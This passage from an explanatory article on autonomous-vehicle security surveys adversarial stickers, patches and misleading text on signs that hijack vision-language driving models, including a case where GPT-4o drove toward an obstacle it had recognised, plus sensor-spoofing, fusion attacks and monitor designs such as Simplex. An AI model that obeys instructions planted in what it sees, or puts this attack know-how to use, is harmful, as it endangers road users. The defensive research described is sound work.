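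This gave 30 combinations of six kinds of sticker and five sign-reading functions. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers when the attacks were tested on models they had not been designed for.

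The exception was one car's stop-sign function, which failed in every run with two of the six kinds of sticker. The original papers had reported that each of these two attacks succeeded less than 50 per cent of the time, so a product from a major brand can be easier to fool than a research model. None of the six kinds of sticker fooled the same car's speed-limit function.

The researchers found a likely reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. A false sign therefore has to fool such a car only once, but a sticker meant to hide a real sign has to work every time the car could detect it.

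If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent looks, the chances of success are

hiding a sign: pⁿ

making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a car looks at a sign ten times, a sticker that hides the sign at 90 per cent of looks will hide it at all ten 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of the time. A false sign that works at 10 per cent of looks will work at least once 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent of the time. These calculations assume that the looks are independent, but the car sees the same sticker in much the same light each time, so hiding a sign is easier and creating a false one is harder than calculated here.

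Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to attacks measured at different distances. One attack hid a stop sign in 47.5 per cent of camera frames on average, but in only 3.1 per cent at 15 to 20 metres. A car that remembers the signs it has detected would almost certainly detect the sign at that range, and the attack's calculated overall success rate was 5.2 per cent.

Sign memory can't explain all the results, because the one car without it also resisted every sticker, and the car that failed had it. The researchers describe it only as a possible major factor. The manufacturers' networks may also differ too much from the public ones for the stickers to work on them.

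Memory also makes false signs more dangerous. A manufacturer could require three detections out of ten before the car stores a sign. In the example above, this would cut the success rate of false signs from 65 to 7 per cent, but raise the success rate of hiding real ones from 35 to 93 per cent. The better setting depends on the sign. Missing a real stop sign is probably worse than detecting a false one, but a false high speed limit is worse than a missed one.

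The low speed may have helped the cars. From 50 metres away, a car at 5 mph has about 22 seconds to detect a sign, but at 30 mph it has less than 4. The tests also covered driver-assistance functions, not robotaxis. A robotaxi's software may react to signs without a driver, but it may also check the camera against a stored map or other sensors. The 6.67 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how robotaxis would respond.

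### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving models are vision-language models, which process camera images together with text. They can describe a scene, answer questions about it and recommend an action. Vision-language-action models also control the vehicle's movement. Developers hope that both kinds of model will cope better with rare situations, but these models also give attackers more ways to attack.

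In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available driving models in simulation. They put a patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and another on a motorway billboard. With the patches, the models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average, or three to four seconds at two frames a second, so a filter that removes only single-frame errors would not catch them.

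*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), by the same team, tested patches made for one model on the other two. The patches kept 73 to 91 per cent of their effect, far more than the stickers kept on Wang and colleagues' cars. The comparison is unfair because the simulation leaves out much of what makes printed patches fail and counts success frame by frame. Still, the result suggests that an attacker may not need to know which model a car runs. Models with similar image-processing components shared more weaknesses, so using several models across a fleet adds little protection if they are all built on the same component.

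Other evidence favours vision-language models. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found that those fine-tuned for driving tasks lost less than 8 per cent of their performance on average under attacks not used in their training, while conventional networks lost 33 to 74 per cent. Fernandez and colleagues' attack was probably harder to resist, because an algorithm improved each patch by querying a driving model about 6,000 times. A model may well withstand existing attacks but fail against one designed for it.

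### Misleading text on signs

Driving models that can read text can also follow instructions meant to mislead them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with misleading instructions in pictures given to DriveLM, a driving system based on a vision-language model, and changed its decision in 81.8 per cent of cases. They also tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle that had another robot in its path. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrongly output a decision to drive on in about 4 per cent of tests without a sign and in 88 to 93 per cent with one. For the open model InternVL, the error rate rose from 17 per cent to between 42 and 54 per cent.

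In one of its written explanations, GPT-4o recognised the other robot and the risk of a collision, but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to move forward. It had perceived the obstacle correctly, so adversarial training that helps a network recognise obstacles would not have prevented the mistake.

Removing all text from the images would stop the attack, but the car could not then read a temporary sign held by a road worker. Authenticating instructions works for a smart speaker with a few known users, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation. They propose filters, training models to disregard adversarial text, and certified masking, but tested none of these. The mask would also have to be large enough to cover the whole sign.

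A simple rule could limit the damage: text the car reads may make it more cautious but may never cancel a stop for an obstacle it has detected. An attacker could still halt the car with a false instruction, but could no longer use a sign to make it drive into something it had recognised.

Text still fooled driving models in a 2026 competition described in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The 54 teams altered pictures from six cameras around a car and could add words to the questions put to the models. The organisers called text inside the camera images "a persistent vulnerability". The competition measured wrong answers to questions about traffic scenes, so it does not show how often a car would have crashed.

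### Does hardening carry over?

Engineers can avoid retraining a whole vision-language model by hardening only its vision encoder, the part that converts images into numbers for the language model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trains the encoder with two aims. An image with a patch should produce nearly the same numbers as the clean image did in the original encoder, and clean images should produce the same numbers as before, so that the rest of the model can use the hardened encoder without retraining. This method is unlikely to help against misleading text, because a useful encoder has to pass on the text on signs.

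Hardening can also carry over from one task to another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, trained robot models to resist attacks on some tasks and applied the resulting changes to models for other tasks, with no further adversarial training. In physical trials with printed patches, average success at the new tasks rose from 20.3 to 45.8 per cent. The robots still failed more than half the time, and their tasks involved handling objects rather than driving.

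NutVLM, the defence by Peng and colleagues, leaves the driving model unchanged. A detector sorts images into clean ones, ones with a patch and ones with faint changes throughout. The system greys out patches, and for faint changes it adds corrective words to the model's instructions. Under the strongest attack in the main test, the defence raised the model's average score only slightly, from 40.86 to 41.74 out of 100, while the undefended model scored 45.03 without an attack. The defence also lowered the score on questions about traffic lights from 59.03 to 54.77, a loss that matters more for a car than the small gain in the average.

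Some robustness figures for driving models come from tests without an attacker. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that better training halved the loss from image corruption such as blur, from 0.98 to 0.48 points on a driving score above 90. This will help drivers in bad weather, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little testing of attacks on complete driving systems in settings where the model's decisions affect what it sees next. Such tests matter because an error on a single frame may do no harm, but a small steering error can grow.

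### Attackers who know the defence

Like an intrusion detector, a hardened model may fail against attackers who adapt to it. Researchers therefore ask for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows the defence and designs attacks to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they studied, most of which had already gone through some adaptive testing. Saxena and colleagues write that adaptive attacks routinely break defences that lack a proof.

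Weak tests often give good results because the defence has disrupted the attack algorithm without making the model more robust. For example, if a filter rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so an algorithm that looks for the direction in which the loss rises finds none. The harmful images still exist, and a tester can find them by replacing the filter with a smooth approximation during the search, or by designing the images to fool another model and then trying them on this one.

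Testers can expose such a failure by gradually allowing the attack to make larger changes, until it can replace the whole image. Accuracy should then fall to almost nothing, because the attack can remove the sign entirely. If accuracy stays high, the attack is too weak to test the defence.

By this standard, much of the evidence on driving models is preliminary. NutVLM's main test used a fixed collection of attacked videos, none of them designed to get past its detector. Zhang, Yang and their team tested their method against adaptive attacks and found limits to what it covers.

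The 2026 competition also shows why testing a defence against one strong attack is not enough. In the second phase, the organisers added a model that the teams could not see. The team that led against the known model finished fifth, and the team that had been eighteenth came second. A manufacturer that tested a defence only against the first phase's winner would have learned little about the attacks that worked best on both models.

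## Does redundancy protect against an attacker as well as against a fault?

A vehicle can carry a second sensor, computer or brake circuit that corrects or replaces the first, so it doesn't have to depend on one hardened camera model. This redundancy works very well against random faults, but it stops an attacker only if the attacker has to defeat each part separately.

Two channels, each a complete path from sensor to brake, seldom fail together if their failures are independent. Real channels, however, share a power supply, a software library, a batch of chips or the weather, and one event that disables several of them at once is a common-cause failure. Reliability engineers often write p for the chance that one channel fails in a given hour and β for the share of failures that affect both:

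P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1/10,000 and β = 1 per cent, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 100 million. The 1 per cent of failures that are shared therefore cause 99 per cent of the double failures. A third identical channel hardly helps, because a shared failure disables it too and the total stays at one in a million. Cutting β to 0.1 per cent would reduce the total to about one in nine million with only two channels.

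Under attack, β, the fraction of channel failures that affect both channels, is close to 1 if the channels run the same software, because the same exploit works on both. If they run different software, the attacker needs two exploits, so using different software protects against an attacker more than duplicating a channel does.

Diversity is also harder to achieve than it seems. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Neural networks have a similar problem. Fernandez and colleagues found that patches made for one driving model also misled others with similar image-processing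 components.

### What robotaxi makers duplicate

The robotaxi operator Waymo describes its vehicles' backup systems in its public safety report. A second computer runs all the time and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. Each vehicle has two braking systems, either of which can stop it, and two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies. Its inertial measurement systems cross-check one another, and separate collision-avoidance systems scan the road ahead and behind in case the main software misses something. Waymo said in 2024 that its sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars.

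Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, uses two separate perception subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and LiDAR. Each builds its own picture of the surroundings. Mobileye has argued that this cuts the test driving it needs to roughly the square root of what a single combined system would require. The argument depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If 1 per cent of failures were shared, two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together about a hundred times as often as independent ones.

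Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with cars that had several cameras but no LiDAR or radar. Extra cameras help if a lens or cable breaks, but an image projected onto the road can deceive every camera that faces it.

All three designs deal mainly with failures. If a backup computer accepts updates signed with the same keys as the main one, it protects the car from a dead chip but not from a malicious update. The makers have published little about how much software their channels share, so outsiders can't estimate β for an attack.

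### Combining readings when one may be false

With three sensors and a voter that works correctly, two matching readings outvote a false one. In general, a majority vote needs 2f + 1 sensors to tolerate f false ones. Speed or distance readings rarely match exactly, so the voter also needs a rule for readings that are close but not equal.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, solved this by having each sensor report a range. If the sensor meets its specification, the true value lies somewhere in that range. The algorithm for n sensors, of which at most f are wrong, has two steps:

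1. Find every value that lies in at least n − f of the ranges.
2. Output the range from the lowest such value to the highest.

The result always contains the true value, because at least n − f sensors are correct and every correct sensor's range contains the true value. Rushby (2002) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*.

Suppose two honest sensors report speed ranges of [9.5, 10.5] and [9.8, 10.8] metres per second, and an attacker controls a third sensor. With n = 3 and f = 1, a value must lie in at least two of the three ranges.

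| Attacker's reading | Result | Does the reading overlap the result? |
|---|---|---|
| [13.5, 14.5] | [9.8, 10.5] | No, so the system can flag the sensor |
| [10.5, 11.5] | [9.8, 10.8] | Yes |
| [9.0, 12.0] | [9.5, 10.8] | Yes |

The crude false reading in the first row has no effect on the result and exposes the attacker. The subtler one in the second row widens the resulting interval from 0.7 to 1.0 metres per second and goes undetected. If the controller uses the midpoint, its speed estimate rises from 10.15 to 10.3 metres per second. The error is bounded, but a position calculated from that speed alone would be off by an extra 9 metres after a minute.

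In the third row, the attacker claims to have a very imprecise sensor, and the result becomes wider than either honest range. Marzullo showed that three sensors are enough to tolerate one false sensor if the system knows how wide each range may be and rejects anything wider. Without that check, the system needs four sensors to keep the result no wider than the range of at least one correct sensor.

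A tiny change in one reading can also make the method's output jump. If the attacker's range starts at 10.80, the upper end of the result is 10.8, but if it starts at 10.81, the upper end drops to 10.5. Rushby generally prefers a related method by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the output.

All of this fails if more than f sensors are wrong. Suppose the attacker controls two of the three sensors and reports [13.5, 14.5] and [13.6, 14.6]. The result is [13.6, 14.5], which excludes the true speed, and the system flags the one uncompromised sensor as faulty.

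Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016), in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied attackers who know the fusion algorithm and can read the other sensors' messages on a shared bus. An attacker who transmits last can see every correct range and place the false one where it does the most damage. They recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first. An attacker who controls a precise sensor then has to send a false range before seeing many of the others, while one who controls an imprecise sensor sees more but can do less harm.

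In a simulation, three military ground robots drove in a line at 10 miles per hour, with an alarm set to go off whenever the combined speed range extended outside 9.5 to 10.5. When the least precise sensors transmitted first, the attacker caused a false alarm about excessive speed in 15.3 per cent of runs. Combining each sensor's reading with its earlier ones cut this to 3 per cent. When the most precise sensors transmitted first, there were no false alarms, with or without the earlier readings. On a real robot, having the most precise sensors transmit first reduced the average width of the combined range from 0.65 to 0.40 metres per second under the stronger attack.

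These results assume that each sensor can transmit only in its own time slot. A plain CAN bus has no such restriction, so one compromised device could send readings in the name of several sensors and exceed f by itself. Message authentication prevents this only if the sensors don't share a key.

A sensor can also briefly give wrong readings without being under attack, for example when a wheel slips. A system that discards a sensor after one bad reading loses redundancy it may need later. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to distinguish such faults from attacks.

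### Sensors that measure different things

A car's sensors mostly measure different quantities, which a model of its motion can link. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a computer can recover the true state in spite of false readings. They write the system as

x(t+1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

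The state x contains quantities such as position and speed, and A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The readings y depend on the state through C, and e is whatever the attacker adds to them. The attacker can make e any size, but it is zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control.

Two different states must never produce the same readings. The computer can correct attacks on any q sensors exactly when, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors would each give different readings without an attack in at least one step.

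To prove this, suppose an attacker can falsify q sensors and only 2q sensors can distinguish two states. The attacker could falsify half of those 2q sensors to match the wrong state. The readings would be the same as if the wrong state were real and the attacker had falsified the other half, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart, however much computing power it had. With p sensors in total, q must therefore be less than p/2, and recovery is never guaranteed if an attacker can control at least half the sensors.

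Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all combinations of A and C reach this limit, but a car can easily be an exception. Suppose it has three speed sensors and two position sensors, one using satellites and the other LiDAR. It can't correct an attack on even one position sensor, although the limit for five sensors is two false ones. If one position sensor reads a constant 10 metres further along the road than the other, the speed sensors can't show which is right, because the speed is the same in both positions. Only the two position sensors can distinguish the two states, and correcting one attack requires more than 2 × 1 such sensors. The car needs a third position sensor, since a fourth speed sensor wouldn't help. Designers should therefore count the independent sources for each quantity.

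Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computing. The best method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings, but this search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors responsible, but it may tolerate fewer attacks.

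The theorem assumes that the computer knows the laws of motion exactly, that they are linear, that the sensors have no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Real cars meet none of the first three conditions perfectly. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the approach to noisy sensors. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles under Sensor Attacks* (Yang and Lv, 2021) uses several sensors for the same quantity to keep the estimation error within a bound that doesn't depend on the attacker's signal, but demonstrates this only with numerical examples. Even with these methods, noise gives an attacker some freedom, because a false reading within the sensor's normal error looks like a genuine one.

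### Computers that must agree

So far we have assumed that one reliable computer receives all the readings. If that computer may be compromised, the vehicle needs several computers that can agree on what to do even when some of them behave arbitrarily, a problem known as Byzantine agreement. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f such faulty computers takes at least 3f + 1 computers in total.

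Three computers are too few to tolerate a compromise of one of them. Suppose A sends "brake" to B and "drive on" to C. When B and C exchange the commands they received, C reports "drive on". B can't tell whether A sent two different commands or C is misreporting the one it received. With a fourth computer, D, B, C and D can each forward A's command to the other two and follow the majority. If A sent "brake" to two of them and "drive on" to the third, all three see the same two-to-one majority and brake. If A sent "brake" to all three and C misreports it, B and D still see two "brake" commands against one.

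The rule assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that the computers can't prove to one another what they received. If they sign their messages, C can show B the command that A signed, and fewer computers are enough. If the attacker can also delay messages unpredictably, 3f + 1 computers are still needed, even with signatures.

*On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compares Byzantine agreement with Marzullo's method by how much disagreement a false input can cause. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because if an attacker fools a camera that four computers all rely on, they will agree on a pedestrian who isn't there.

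### Attacks on sensor fusion

Most driving software doesn't count votes. It gives each sensor a weight according to how precise it seems at the moment. For two position estimates with standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the weight of the first is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If satellite positioning has an error of 1 metre and LiDAR an error of 0.1 metres, the satellite position gets a weight of about 1 per cent in the combined estimate, and a false shift of 3 metres in the satellite position moves that estimate by 3 centimetres. If the LiDAR's error rises to 1 metre, for example on a road with few landmarks, the satellite position's weight becomes 50 per cent and the same false shift moves the estimate by 1.5 metres.

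In 2020, Junjie Shen and colleagues showed that exploiting this weakness was practical. They spoofed satellite signals in recorded drives and waited for moments when the satellite position could override the more reliable sensors. In tests on Baidu Apollo's localisation software, up to two minutes of spoofing with well-chosen settings shifted the position estimate far enough to send the car off the road at least 97 per cent of the time. Until then, many engineers had regarded fusion as a defence against satellite spoofing.

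The estimator, usually a Kalman filter, is designed for random errors. Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that an attacker can shape false readings to resemble these errors. One later defence, by Shen and others, compares the estimated position with the lane markings in the camera image. The markings provide the missing third source for the car's sideways position, at least where they are visible.

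In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues attacked perception by shaping an ordinary-looking roadside object, such as a traffic cone, so that neither the camera's network nor the LiDAR's would detect it. The method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in their tests, and in simulation a car running Apollo hit the object every time. Camera and LiDAR use different physics, but one object evaded both, so an attacker can deliberately create a common-cause failure.

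Defences have improved since. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, reports that benchmarks confirm fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, and that some researchers have applied mathematical robustness certificates to systems that fuse several sensors. But the review also describes attacks that falsify only the LiDAR data and still dominate the combined result, and concludes that attackers and defenders are in an arms race. It lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion. The published success rates of the other 55 are therefore little evidence of how well those attacks would work on a car with several kinds of sensor.

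The fusion rule also determines which attacks remain possible. In the illustration below, each sensor independently misses 1 per cent of real objects and reports a nonexistent object in 1 per cent of checks.

| Rule for reporting an object | Real objects missed | False objects reported | What control of one sensor allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% | Adding objects |
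| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% | Hiding objects |
| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% | Neither, without another sensor's error |

Two-out-of-three voting looks best, but it gives every sensor equal weight. Radar can't read a sign and a camera struggles in the dark, so on a given night the car may have only one or two useful votes. An attacker who controls one of the three sensors also raises the error rates to 1.99 per cent, because an error by either of the other two is now enough to decide the vote.

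### From a false reading to a braking car

An error that gets past fusion must still pass through the rest of the software before it affects the brakes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and drew a graph for each attack. Each graph shows the error's path from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and what must be true for it to reach the next stage.

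Tracking software stops many errors because it follows each object across frames and tolerates an occasional missed detection. An attacker who wants to hide an object therefore has to keep hiding it. Earlier work found that misleading a prediction for six frames in a row was much harder than for one. Weather, lighting and the attacker's limited knowledge of the car also make the errors an attacker can cause less precise than in the laboratory.

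Other attacks fail because the car brakes hard only for objects that seem close, and close objects produce many LiDAR points and camera pixels, which are difficult to fake. According to the review, it remains difficult to make a false object appear within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR with a robust detector. LiDAR fingerprints make this even harder.

Real driving software also contains simple safeguards that research models often leave out. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. A published attack that made a parked car seem about to pull out would therefore probably fail against Apollo. Several other attacks target a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

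An attacker can, however, exploit the car's motion prediction to get around the distance limit, without placing a false object near the car. Suppose a false vehicle appears 40 metres ahead in the next lane and moves sideways by 5 centimetres in each frame, or half a metre per second at ten frames a second. Software that looks five seconds ahead predicts that the vehicle will move 2.5 metres sideways, into the car's own lane, and the car may brake for it. This attack requires a steady and fairly precise false signal over many frames, and the reviewers present it as plausible rather than as demonstrated on a commercial car.

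Position errors spread more widely, because detection, prediction and planning all use the vehicle's own position. In a small experiment on recorded driving data, the reviewers shifted this position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a detector that combines camera and LiDAR missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Combining sensors can therefore do harm when their timing disagrees, even if both provide genuine readings. Checking timestamps before fusion would be a simple precaution.

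These experiments used a few selected scenes, and the graphs record expert judgements rather than measurements. Fifteen specialists each checked one graph and mostly found it correct, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. The review leaves out end-to-end driving models and those built on large general-purpose models, so its conclusions about trackers and predictors apply to software with separate stages and may not hold for a single network that turns images directly into a path.

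### Injecting errors on purpose

Fault injection deliberately inserts perception errors to measure their effect on a vehicle. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the list of objects that perception passes to the control software, so the method did not depend on which sensor an error might have come from. They ran 18,356 valid simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors. The control software looked for gaps in the crossing traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach one.

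Without injected errors, the car collided in about 1 per cent of runs, and its average closest distance to another vehicle was 8.62 metres. Injected errors tripled the odds of a collision and reduced that average to 7.02 metres, though the effects differed by type of error.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with normal | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
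| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| False vehicle | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Positions shifted in a straight line | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

Missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision more than twice as much as false detections did. This supports reporting an object if either sensor detects it, although doing so causes more unnecessary braking. Collisions alone are a poor measure, because the straight-line shift brought vehicles 1.5 metres closer together without clearly causing more crashes.

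When the error occurred with a probability of 1 or 5 per cent, it had no measurable effect on the odds of a collision, but at 50 per cent it raised them by a factor of 8.5. Permanent errors were also worse than intermittent ones. Both findings fit the review's conclusion that an error usually has to last to do harm.

The averages describe accidental faults better than attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst case. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no measurable effect. Errors involving the first crossing vehicle multiplied the odds by 6.1, while errors involving the third cut them to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the layout and traffic of the one junction they simulated, and they deliberately used simple control software.

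They also changed the finished object list, after any sensor fusion, so a second sensor could not correct the error. Injecting the same errors into one of two separate perception channels would show how many of these collisions redundancy prevents, and injecting them into both would show how much of that protection is lost when the channels share a weakness.

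## What should the vehicle do once it detects an attack?

Redundant sensors and computers help only if the vehicle changes its behaviour when they disagree. After an alarm, the vehicle may have less than a second to respond, and the attacker may already control a part needed for the response. The right response therefore depends on which parts the vehicle can still trust and how dangerous the attack seems.

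### From a log entry to a full stop

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | What the vehicle does | What it must still be able to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the event and drives on | The memory that holds the record |
| Ignore the source | Discards one sensor's or ECU's data | The detector's choice of culprit, and the remaining sources |
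| Isolate a component | Cuts an ECU off from the network | The gateway or chip that cuts it off, and a substitute for its function |
| Switch controllers | Hands control to simpler, verified software | The simple software, the monitor, their sensors and the actuators |
| Slow down | Reduces speed and leaves more distance | The brakes or motor, and the speed reading |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | Stops in a suitable place | Brakes and steering, and enough perception to find the place |

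Mild responses suit weak alarms, because a car that stopped for every false alarm would be useless. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines several of these responses. Several perception models run side by side, and a voter excludes any model whose output differs too much from the others. If a second monitor finds an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to simpler software that groups LiDAR points into shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Either event also starts a recording that engineers can use to improve the models. The voter fails if one adversarial patch fools most of the models.

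Slowing down is often a good first step because it gives every other response more time. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 metres from 30 km/h.

### When the suspect part controls the brakes

A car can drive without its infotainment unit, so a gateway can cut that unit off at the first serious alarm. But a brake ECU reports readings, receives commands and drives the actuator. If a defence forces it off the CAN bus, the planner's next command to brake won't reach it. A driverless car also lacks the backup found in most ordinary cars, where a driver can still press a pedal connected to the hydraulics.

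An attacker can exploit automatic isolation. If forged messages appear to come from the brake ECU and the detector identifies that ECU as the source, the vehicle disables its own brakes. Voltage fingerprinting makes this attack harder.

A safer order is to start slowing down while the suspect brakes still respond, hand braking over to a second system, check that the car is decelerating, and only then disconnect the first. This requires a second system that the same attack hasn't reached. Without one, the vehicle may have to keep the suspect ECU connected until it has stopped.

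Repair could eventually restore the lost function. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe and Chen, 2026) proposes that each ECU check its own software and restore an earlier version if it finds malware. The ECUs coordinate their restarts because a restart affects the rest of the vehicle. The method relies on protected hardware in each ECU's processor and storage. The earlier version may contain the same flaw that let the attacker in, so the car would still need an update.

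### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. It adds a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. In a car, each cycle runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes an action.
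2. The monitor works out what state the car could be in by the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the car safe from that state, the monitor allows the action.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.
5. The monitor returns control when the car is safely away from the danger, or when a person approves it.

Everything depends on switching early enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 metres per second squared. At speed v it needs

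d = v² / (2 × 6)

metres to stop, or 16.1 metres at 50 km/h. A car 17 metres from a stationary obstacle is therefore still recoverable. But suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and a hijacked controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in between. At the next check the car is 15.6 metres from the obstacle and needs 16.8 metres to stop. To be safe, the monitor has to switch when the obstacle is still about 18.2 metres away.

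On a wet road that halves the braking force, the 16.1 metres become 32. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching rule is limited by the designers' knowledge of the recoverable region. Overestimating the region makes the monitor switch too late, and underestimating it makes the car keep falling back on the simple controller unnecessarily.

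Simplex is especially useful for security because its monitor can block a dangerous command without having to recognise an attack, whether the cause is malware, a sticker or a programming error. The guarantee requires the monitor and the simple controller to run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains, so a crash of their operating system can break it. *S3A* (2012) applied Simplex to malware and had the monitor watch the state of the computer as well as the physical state of the machine. Earlier work had moved the monitor and the simple controller to a separate chip.

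Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a version of this architecture on a small rover. One chip ran two isolated systems. The first ran the neural network and had internet access, while the second controlled the LiDAR, the monitor and the motors and had no internet access. As the rover approached an obstacle, the second system capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

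When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began to stop within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, the rover still completed its 20-metre corridor without a collision, because the safe system capped its speed near the walls. They acknowledge that this was not a full cyberattack, since nobody tried to break through the isolation. The safe system also relied on LiDAR alone, so an attacker who hid an obstacle from the LiDAR would also have hidden it from the monitor.

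*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a simulated car. Its safety layer uses a geometric LiDAR method that provably detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b at distance x, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors work correctly and the obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover LiDAR spoofing or a pedestrian stepping into the road.

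Researchers made the neural network miss a parked obstacle in ten runs of each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, cars driven by the network alone hit it every time, while cars with a safety layer never did. When it was beside the lane, an older safety layer stopped the car so often that it finished only 10 per cent of its routes. The new design finished 70 per cent because it used the lane markings detected by the network to work out which obstacles were in the way. A run ended whenever the car came to a full stop, so the figures don't show how many of the stopped cars could have driven on.

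Using lane markings from an unverified network also creates a vulnerability. The guarantee covers only missed obstacles. An attacker who could both hide an obstacle directly ahead and shift the lane markings might make the safety layer treat it as harmless. The older design would have braked for it.

### Choosing among 33 responses

Simplex chooses between two controllers, but many attacks call for a different response, such as blocking traffic or restarting an ECU. Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, compiled 33 possible responses, from taking no action to a safe mode, and built a system that selects one inside the vehicle. It works in five steps:

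1. The intrusion detector reports the source, the target and the kind of result, such as altered behaviour or a disabled component.
2. REACT rates the attack's impact, I, by adding scores of 0, 1, 10 or 100 for safety, money, operation, privacy and the current speed. The speed score is 0 below 30 km/h and 100 from 75 km/h.
3. From the responses that suit this kind of attack, it picks the one with the greatest benefit whose cost is less than I. The cost is the response's effect on the availability and performance of the vehicle's systems.
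4. It checks that the response is possible, for example that a backup sensor exists. If not, it tries the next one.
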